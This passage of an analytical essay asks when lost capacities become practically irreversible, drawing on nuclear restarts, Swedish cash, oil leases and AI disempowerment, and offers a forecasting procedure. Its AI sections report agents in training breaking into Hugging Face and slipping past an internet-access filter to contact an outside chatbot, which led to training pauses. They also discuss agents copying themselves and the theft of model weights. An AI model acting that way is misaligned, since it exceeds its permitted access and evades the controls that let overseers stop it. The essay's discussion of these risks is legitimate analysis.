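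Recent history gives little reason to expect the danger to halve repeatedly. In August 2025, MacAskill named Hungary among the countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching and extending their power. Eight months later, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán. MacAskill could fairly reply that Orbán did not have AGI, but then past cases can't confirm his argument either.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point in his argument. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his main treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and lock-in* has since made a much fuller argument, but argument cannot replace experience with AGI, which nobody had when the paper was written.

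### Losing influence without a struggle

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that nobody has to intend, unlike MacAskill's scenario, in which rulers want to keep power. States and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As machines become better and cheaper at the work, institutions can neglect people without harming themselves. Citizens may keep the vote, but they lose the bargaining power that helped make governments respect it.

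A general strike can stop most of a country's economy in a day if people do 70% of the work, but if they do only 5%, the government can wait for them to give up. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to keep it in others, since companies that no longer need many workers can still fund politicians and own the media.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had described part of this process in a 2023 paper, which *Gradual Disempowerment* cites. They foresaw companies handing control to AI to work faster and trade with other automated companies. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, even if every manager preferred human control.

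The loss could begin while people still have their jobs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AIs working alone. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, while the AI shapes the values expressed in their work. The economy could then drift away from what people want without a rise in unemployment, so a forecaster who watched only employment figures would miss the change.

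However, the economic premise is open to doubt. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* to work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one of their scenarios, useful tasks have a maximum complexity, so AI eventually does all of them and wages' share of income collapses. In another, tasks can become more complex without limit, and workers keep their share at least initially. Workers would have very different bargaining power in the two scenarios, and present wages do not show which is right.

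### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Jedlička points out that every feedback loop in the work of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse. Real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people notice what is happening to them and organise against it.

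Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the European Union regulates its labour markets more closely than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can restrict a technology when it chooses. Even so, he expects that fear of advanced AI may cause severe social conflict, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

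Sweden's experience with cash supports him, since the decline in its use prompted a law to slow it, though a weak one. His own historical examples are also mixed, and he concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. In their reply to the prospect of revolt, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could use AI to strengthen their security forces. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about bargaining power, opposition will be most effective while people's work is still needed, so the timing of resistance matters too.

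Differences between countries might also help, because a country that delegated less would keep people who could teach others, much as reactors in Spain and Switzerland preserve skills that Germany could draw on. That country might soon delegate more, though, if its automated neighbours became much richer. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth or uniform, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only that it is a serious risk, which does not require a smooth decline.

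### A threshold in 15 to 20 years?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to date the loss by proposing a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions cannot rebuild human capacity through their normal processes. Rebuilding would still be possible, but human experts would have to compete for funding with faster, cheaper AI, and an institution acting in its own interest would not fund them.

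In Sahoo's account, AI-driven media direct attention to visible crises. Agencies move their experts from prevention to emergencies, delegate more decisions to AI, and so lose more of the people who could question those decisions. The model describes this with the equation

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − αu)

Here C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, D is the share of decisions the institution delegates, and u is 1 in years when it doesn't use that capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates every decision and never uses this capacity loses 17% of what remains each year. With these values, Sahoo reports that institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. Other values give 8 to 50 years. Formal channels for challenging the AI delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

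The equation cannot show that recovery becomes impossible beyond some level, because it contains no recovery at any level. Even if delegation stops and people use their judgement every day, C only stays where it is. The threshold is therefore a line that the modeller draws across a smooth decline, and the date depends on where it goes. The table gives the years needed to reach different levels, assuming complete delegation and disuse:

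| Threshold, as a share of starting capacity | Slow loss (5% a year) | Sahoo's baseline (17% a year) | Fast loss (30% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 45 | 12 | 6 |
| 5% | 58 | 16 | 8 |

The evidence for the rates is also weak. To support the 9% loss from disuse, Sahoo says that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month, but the source cited is a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. To test the model, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars, so these percentages must be shares of a much smaller total. The figures also measure spending rather than expertise, and most are from years when agencies could delegate very little to AI.

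The forecast of 15 to 20 years therefore deserves almost no weight. The idea behind it is more useful, because an institution may reach a point where keeping its experts costs more than it seems to be worth. Suppose a benefits office could keep enough staff to work without AI for €150 million a year. If it expects the AI to fail badly once in 50 years, at a cost of €5 billion, the staff save it only €100 million a year on average, and it lets them go. If it then comes to expect such a failure once in 20 years, after an accident elsewhere, the staff would save it €250 million a year, and rebuilding the team becomes worthwhile. An institution that crosses this kind of threshold can go back as long as somebody can still train the staff.

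### Can people take back what they delegate?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a qualitative test for when disempowerment becomes permanent. They argue that delegating to AI is not disempowerment in itself, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way back.

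This is close to asking whether people could withdraw the delegation in practice as well as in law, a distinction that also matters for vetoes over oil drilling. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how much of each safeguard is enough, and they warn that there is no agreed scale for comparing what AI can do with people's ability to control it.

Some parts of the test are measurable. Sahoo suggests five indicators:

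- how much faster the AI makes a recommendation than people make a decision
- how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs
- how well institutions coordinate without AI
- how often people challenge its recommendations
- how far policy moves towards aims that nobody endorsed

An agency could get the first two from its records and test coordination by running an exercise with the AI switched off. Policy drift is much harder to measure because people disagree about what they have endorsed.

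The number of challenges is hard to interpret. Suppose officials review 1,000 recommendations a month and challenge every wrong one. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the number of challenges falls from 100 to 20, although the officials are as capable as before. Sharma and colleagues likewise caution that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. An agency could test the officials by adding known errors to the recommendations and counting how many they catch. It should also count how many challenges succeed, since Sahoo points out that a complaints procedure is of little use if other AIs judge the complaints and reject nearly all of them.

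### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Jedlička contrasts models released this way, by developers such as Meta and DeepSeek, with models such as GPT-4, which customers could use only through the company's own service. A company can withdraw a model if it runs the only copy, but not after it has published the weights. Publication is therefore as clear a point of commitment as granting an oil lease, and it is harder to reverse because a government can buy back a lease.

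Deleting every copy would be possible in theory, but if 1,000 people have one and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them do so is about one in 23,000. A single surviving copy is enough to make more. Finnveden and colleagues' imagined institution would rely on this same durability.

A developer that doesn't publish its model's weights can still lose control of them if someone steals them. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model.

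Even so, a developer that publishes a model loses control of only that model. It can still decide not to publish the next one, and governments can still regulate how businesses use the published model or who may buy the computers needed to run the largest models. How much the loss matters depends on what the model can do. A model that the developer judged safe may become harmful later, because people can go on modifying it and finding new uses for it for years.

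### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers that keep their models' weights private can still stop training, and in 2026 two of them stopped some of their training. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

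On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

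The more extensive pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release a new model in October.

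These pauses count against any claim that developers had already lost the ability to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without a court order, and OpenAI gave up a planned product. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and companies can bear a short pause much more easily than a long one. A company ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose a fifth of its lead in a two-week pause and all of it in a twelve-week pause.

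Competition also affects whether a company tries to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which developers pause at the last minute to solve the alignment problem. In the interview with Rodriguez, he called this a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

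A developer can stop its agents only if it knows what they are doing. In July, the victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. The delay did little harm in this case, but it could be too long if an agent were copying itself to other computers.

### Who writes the code?

Stopping the training of a new model is also different from doing without the models already in use. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These research figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

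These figures show that use of Claude is growing very quickly, but not whether the company could manage without it. Suppose the engineers at each of two companies used to write 100 programs a month. At the first, they still write 100 and AI writes another 400. At the second, they write 20 and AI writes 80. AI writes 80% of the code at both, but if they stopped using it, the first would return at once to its old output, while the second would fall to a fifth of that until its engineers took up the rest of the work again.

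The first company has a problem too, because its engineers would have to maintain five times as much new code as before, most of it written by AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that software written by AI still depends heavily on human judgement, checking and maintenance. It also warns that companies which hire fewer beginners will later have fewer experts. These companies see the savings in their accounts immediately, but may not notice the shortage of experts until something breaks that AI can't repair.

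A company could measure its dependence on AI by having a few randomly chosen teams work without it for a month and recording how much they finish and how many faults they fail to fix. If it repeated the trial every year with similar tasks, it would see whether its staff were becoming less able to work without AI. A month might understate the dependence, since teams can postpone difficult repairs for that long.

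### What would show that the power to refuse has gone?

The strongest evidence that an institution can no longer refuse an AI system would be a failed attempt to stop using it. Suppose a pensions office discovers a serious error in its AI system and switches it off, then switches it on again uncorrected a week later because it cannot pay pensioners any other way. That office has lost the ability to refuse the system for more than a week. An office that never tries to switch the system off provides much weaker evidence, because it may be satisfied with the system.

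Exercises can provide evidence before an emergency if they specify a time limit and a minimum level of service. Suppose a hospital has to keep up 60% of its normal work to treat urgent cases. If its staff can do 80% without AI, the hospital can refuse to use AI. If they can do only 40% but regain 5 percentage points a month with practice, they need four months to reach 60%, which is too long if urgent patients can wait only a few days. Temporary staff who added 20 points immediately would restore the hospital's ability to refuse, at a cost it could calculate in advance.

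The pauses and the figures for AI-written code do not show how long Anthropic or OpenAI could maintain its own systems without AI, or whether either company could last a year without it while its rivals continued. They also do not show whether the companies' customers could do without the models for a month.

Exercises in single organisations would also miss a risk to society as a whole. A hospital that switches off its AI for a day can borrow staff from its neighbours or send patients to them. If every hospital in the region relied on the same model and had to stop using it on the same day, none would have staff to lend. Each hospital could therefore pass its own test even though the region could not stop using the model everywhere at once.

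## What the cases share and where they differ

People have judged whether a loss is practically irreversible from evidence such as market leads, temperature records, contract clauses and rebuilding times. Only one of their dated forecasts, the one for Swedish cash, has reached its target date.

| Case | Capacity at stake | Measure | Proposed threshold | Who declared it crossed | What happened next |
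|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards and railway gauges | Changing a shared standard | Lead in adopters, cost of conversion | The lead at which every newcomer chooses the leader | David, for QWERTY | QWERTY stayed, but several countries changed gauge |
| Ocean currents and ice sheets | Restoring them after a collapse | Variance and autocorrelation | For the Atlantic, a tipping point around 2065 | Nobody, though Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen forecast it | Morr and colleagues found that the method gives such dates even when no collapse is coming |
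| US oil leases | Refusing to allow drilling | Wording of the lease | Issuing a lease without a veto | Federal appeals judges | The judges required an impact statement before such leases |
| Cash in Sweden | Paying in cash | Shops' costs and profits on cash sales | 24 March 2023 | Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf | 88% of shops still took cash that June |
| Closed nuclear stations | Generating power again | State of the parts, restart time and cost | Cutting up the reactor vessel | Merz called Germany's decision irreversible | Germany is still dismantling, while an American station has loaded fuel |
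| Nuclear weapons | Building a weapon again, which disarmers want to prevent | Time to rebuild | None agreed | The White House said strikes had "obliterated" Iran's facilities | US agencies still put Iran up to a year from a bomb |
| Elected governments | Removing a government and repairing the damage | Democracy scores | Ten years of decline | V-Dem called later recovery "close to impossible" | Hungarians removed Orbán after 16 years, but recovery is unfinished |
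| Human skills | Working without AI | Performance without the tool | AI at about 85% of expert ability | Park and colleagues put GPT-4 just past it | Norwegian doctors did about as well after giving up AI as before |
| Artificial intelligence | Refusing or stopping AI systems | Remaining human capacity to contest decisions | 15 to 20 years of delegation | Nobody, though Sahoo forecast it | Two developers paused some of their training in 2026 |

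### Do people mean "cannot" or "will not"?

When people call a loss in technology or institutions irreversible, they usually mean that someone could reverse it but nobody will. This is true of QWERTY, Swedish payment habits and Merz's statement about German nuclear power. Nobody could reverse the loss of Greenland's ice, and the same is nearly true of publishing an AI model, because nobody can reliably delete the copies. An oil lease falls in between, because the government can sometimes buy it back.

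The pattern therefore holds for most of the cases outside climate science. It may be less common among losses in general. People rarely argue about losses that nobody could reverse, so a collection of disputed cases will contain too few such losses.

### Do the supporting parts go first?

The Palisades nuclear station fits the expectation that staff, suppliers, licences and habits disappear before the capacity they support. According to the State of Michigan (2022), it shut down when its fuel ran out and its contract to sell power expired, and it had employed 600 people. The reactor remained after the fuel, the contract and the jobs were gone. In Sweden, banks closed most of their deposit counters for businesses while most shops still took cash. TVN24's *Szwecja wprowadza obowiązek gotówki dla sklepów* reports that the Riksbank has since opened two cash depots to help keep notes in circulation.

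In other cases the order was different. Bombs wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but the uranium probably survived. An agency that issues an ordinary oil lease loses its veto at once but keeps all its staff. Poland's ruling party took over the Constitutional Tribunal directly, before the legal profession had declined.

The rule seems to hold when people abandon a capacity but not when somebody deliberately removes it, so it isn't a general rule. A forecaster will learn more by asking which missing part would take longest to replace, whatever order the parts disappeared in.

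### Do the people who declare a loss final have a stake in it?

Entergy closed its Palisades nuclear plant in May 2022 and announced that operators had taken the reactor out of service "for the final time". It had announced the closure in 2017, and it described the plant's sale to Holtec as completing its planned exit from the business of selling nuclear power on the open market. Less than four months after the closure, Michigan's governor announced a plan with Holtec to reopen the plant.

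But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does not sell electricity, used similar language. In *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, a web page about preparations for the restart, the NRC writes that the station "permanently ceased operations". "Permanently" presumably describes the station's official status rather than a forecast.

El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es* (2026) reports that Merz regretted Germany's exit from nuclear power but had a political reason to treat the matter as closed, because his coalition agreement included the exit.

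Most of the people in the table who said a threshold had been crossed were researchers or judges with no obvious commercial or political stake. People who say a loss is reversible can also have a stake, as Holtec and the German nuclear industry do. It is more useful to ask whether the speaker controls the outcome than whether they have a stake in it. Entergy could sell the station for dismantling, so its plans were better evidence of what would happen than an outsider's opinion, at least until a new owner changed them.

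### Do cost forecasts predict behaviour better than politics?

The Swedish forecast seems to suggest so, because it was nearly right about how people would pay but did not predict the law that followed. But the researchers got customers' behaviour right mainly by extending a trend. They measured shops' costs, and shops kept accepting cash for years longer than the model implied, even though no law yet required it.

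The political response also went beyond the law on shops. TVN24 reports that the Riksbank suspended its digital krona project in 2023, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown how important physical money was. But the evidence doesn't support the rule, because one forecast can't establish a general pattern and this one got an important part of people's behaviour wrong.

### Where the cases differ

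When one authority decides, as with a lease or a reactor, a forecaster can study its legal powers, its promises and the people in charge, but the situation can change in a day. When thousands of people decide, as with cash or keyboards, the forecaster has better statistics, and sudden reversals are less likely unless a law or a merger leaves the decision to fewer people.

When a recovery involves several organisations, its chance of success also depends on how many of them must take part. If ten organisations must all cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of recovery is only 35%. If any one of the ten is enough, the chance is 65% even when each has only a 10% chance of cooperating. Converting a shared railway gauge is closer to the first case, while preserving a skill is closer to the second, because one surviving school can train teachers for the rest.

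Barriers to reversing a loss can be physical or legal. A parliament can remove a legal barrier with one vote, but investors know it can restore the barrier just as quickly. Physical damage usually builds up on a schedule that an outsider could follow. The two kinds of barrier are often connected. For example, German law requires owners to dismantle their closed reactors, so the physical barrier grows each year that parliament leaves the law unchanged.

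Some capacities are easy to test without an emergency. A hospital can ask its doctors to work for a day without AI, and a town can find out whether its shops could sell food during a card failure. Others are very hard to test. Rehearsing a reactor restart means doing most of the work, a state that built a bomb to measure how long rebuilding takes would have undone its disarmament, and voters can't practice removing their government. Forecasters have to rely on partial tests here, such as inspecting a reactor's pipes or checking whether a government obeys a court ruling against it.

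### A forecasting procedure

These steps work for most of the cases, although they need better data for some than for others:

1. Name the capacity, the actor who might restore it, the budget and the time horizon.
2. Find the part that would take longest to rebuild.
3. Take its rebuilding time from cases in which people actually rebuilt something similar.
4. Estimate separately how likely the actor is to try.
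5. Revise the estimate after each drill or inspection.

People can often replace several parts at once, so the slowest part can determine the total time. Suppose a closed power station needs 18 months to train its staff, two years to get a licence and three years to repair its equipment. If all three can happen at once, reopening takes three years, and training the staff faster saves no time. If the staff can start training only once the equipment works, reopening takes four and a half years.

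At Palisades, the equipment seems to have been the slowest part, since Michigan Public's *Fuel loading begins at Palisades nuclear plant* (2026) attributes the delay to maintenance problems. Single tasks can go much faster than the whole project. World Nuclear News reports that the machine for retrieving the tilted fuel assembly took two weeks to design, build and deliver.

Demonstrated cases are better evidence than plans, because plans usually leave out problems nobody has found yet. A forecast should include failed and abandoned attempts, since a list of successes makes rebuilding look easier than it is. Related cases are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) describes three American stations restarting under the same federal approach. All three could suffer if the federal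 government lost interest.

To estimate whether somebody will try, a forecaster should look at what similar actors have done when acting required some sacrifice. Opinion polls are weaker evidence. Most Swedes, for example, want cash to remain an option, but few use it often enough to pay for the system.

A drill can change an estimate by a calculable amount. Suppose a hospital's managers estimate a 60% chance that its staff could manage for a week without AI. They hold a one-day drill that a capable staff would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 30% of the time. If the staff pass, the estimate rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. If they fail, it falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.28), or about 18%. Failure changes the estimate more than success because even a staff that couldn't manage for a week might get through one day.

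### Applying the procedure to a German reactor

Advocates of nuclear power consider Isar 2, in Bavaria, one of the five easiest reactors to restart. Suppose the capacity in question is generating electricity there again, and the actor is the German government that takes office after the 2029 election. Suppose also that this government needs the power by the end of 2036 and would pay a few billion euros for it.

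The slowest part will probably be the reactor itself. According to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*, the site manager announced in autumn 2026 that the operator had received the last permit it needed for dismantling, which covers the reactor vessel and the radiation shield around it. Workers were already cutting up the parts inside the vessel and preparing to remove the steam generators. Staffing is also a problem. The workforce is 50 years old on average, and the operator expects that within a few years it will have too few skilled people even for dismantling.

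No station is known to have restarted after workers cut up and replaced its reactor vessel, so there is no example of how long that would take. Palisades, the nearest comparison, had an intact vessel. The Radiant report, quoted by World Nuclear News, argues that even more extensively dismantled German reactors could return and that this will remain possible for several years. It may be right, but nobody has tried, so the claim deserves much less weight than a completed restart would.

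Suppose there is a 20% chance that the vessel and steam generators are still in place at the end of 2029. An attempt has a 40% chance of delivering power by the end of 2036 if they are, and a 5% chance if they are not. The overall chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12, or 12%.

German nuclear policy has changed direction before. According to El Periódico, the government agreed on an exit in 2002, and Angela Merkel postponed it in 2010, then accelerated it after the Fukushima accident. Anyone who forecast in 2009 that the exit was settled, or in 2010 that the postponement was, would have been wrong within a year. But those governments were deciding about working reactors, and keeping one open costs far less than rebuilding one that has been dismantled. The owners also don't want a restart. If there is a 5% chance of a serious attempt, and a 12% chance that such an attempt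 would succeed by the end of 2036, the chance that Isar 2 produces power by then is 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6%.

If these guesses are right, the loss is practically irreversible for that government over that horizon. Political will is still the larger obstacle, but even a government certain to try would now have only a 12% chance of success, compared with 40% if the vessel and steam generators were certain to be in place.

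An inspection of Isar 2 would help, although nobody can run a restart drill there. The estimate would rise from 0.6% to 2% if inspectors found the vessel and steam generators in place at the end of 2029, and fall to 0.25% if they didn't. The estimate of political will might also change, since a government is more likely to order a restart if its engineers think it can work.

### Declaring a loss too early or too late

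People who declare a loss final too early give up something they could have recovered, and they may make the mistake permanent by scrapping what is left. If Holtec had cut up the Palisades reactor in the summer of 2022, when the station was officially closed for good, the later offers of public money would have come too late.

People who declare a loss irreversible too late rely on a means of recovery they no longer have. The US nuclear weapons agency planned to make Fogbank again and then discovered how much of the method it had forgotten. A hospital might buy AI software assuming its doctors could take over in a breakdown, and find out only when the software fails that they can't.

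The relative cost of these errors determines how low the probability of restoration should be before somebody declares a loss final. Let p be that probability, E the cost of giving up too early and L the cost of giving up too late. Giving up has the lower expected cost when

p × E < (1 − p) × L

which means that p must be below L/(E + L). If giving up too early is nine times as costly, p must be below 0.1. If it is four times as costly, p must be below 0.2. Two observers can therefore reasonably use different thresholds for the same loss. A company that pays to store old equipment may want to give up sooner than a government that would need the equipment in a war.

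It is hard to tell from past cases which error is more common. The error in a premature declaration stays hidden unless somebody ignores the declaration and manages to reverse the loss. A late declaration usually comes to light only in an emergency, so a country could count for decades on a capacity it had already lost.

### The value of waiting

Sometimes a decision-maker can avoid both errors by waiting for better information. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed this idea, which economists call quasi-option value. It applies when a choice is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and people can learn more before choosing. For example, a government that is unsure how valuable a forest is can preserve it now and still decide to clear it later, but clearing it now would rule out preserving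 it.

Suppose a town can sign a permanent contract that pays €6 million at once. Later, the contract will either bring in another €10 million or cost €20 million, with equal chances. Signing now is worth 6 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = €1 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours signing.

If the town waits, it gives up the first €6 million. Without new information, signing later would lose €5 million on average, so the town would refuse and gain nothing. But if it learns the outcome before deciding, it signs only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = €5 million.

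OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. For the town, waiting is worth €5 million, signing now €1 million and refusing for good nothing, so the quasi-option value is €4 million. Some economists instead count the whole €5 million that information adds once the town has decided to wait. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that this kind of option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. It also notes that some conclusions change when people can commit by degrees, as when they lease part of a forest or dismantle part of a reactor. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how quasi-option value relates to a similar concept used for business investments.

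Information is rarely perfect. Suppose the town waits for a forecast of the contract's outcome and follows it. If the forecast is right with probability r in both the good and the bad case, waiting is worth 15r − 10 million euros. At 80% accuracy, waiting is worth €2 million, still more than signing now is worth. Below about 73%, the town would do better to sign at once. Waiting for an unreliable warning sign, like the statistics behind the 2065 date for the Atlantic circulation, may therefore be worth very little.

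Researchers have few estimates of how large quasi-option values are. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay, but the sample was small and the choice was hypothetical.

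The main objection to waiting is that it can also close options. For example, the other party may withdraw the town's contract. If the probability of this is q, waiting with perfect information is worth 5 × (1 − q) million euros, and signing now is better if q exceeds 0.8. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. A government that delays may avoid spending money it can't recover, but warming continues and some of the damage may also be irreversible.

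Delaying a decision on Isar 2 does not preserve the government's choice while the owner is dismantling the reactor. Pausing the dismantling would preserve it, but would be worth paying for only if the government might learn something in the meantime that would change its mind.
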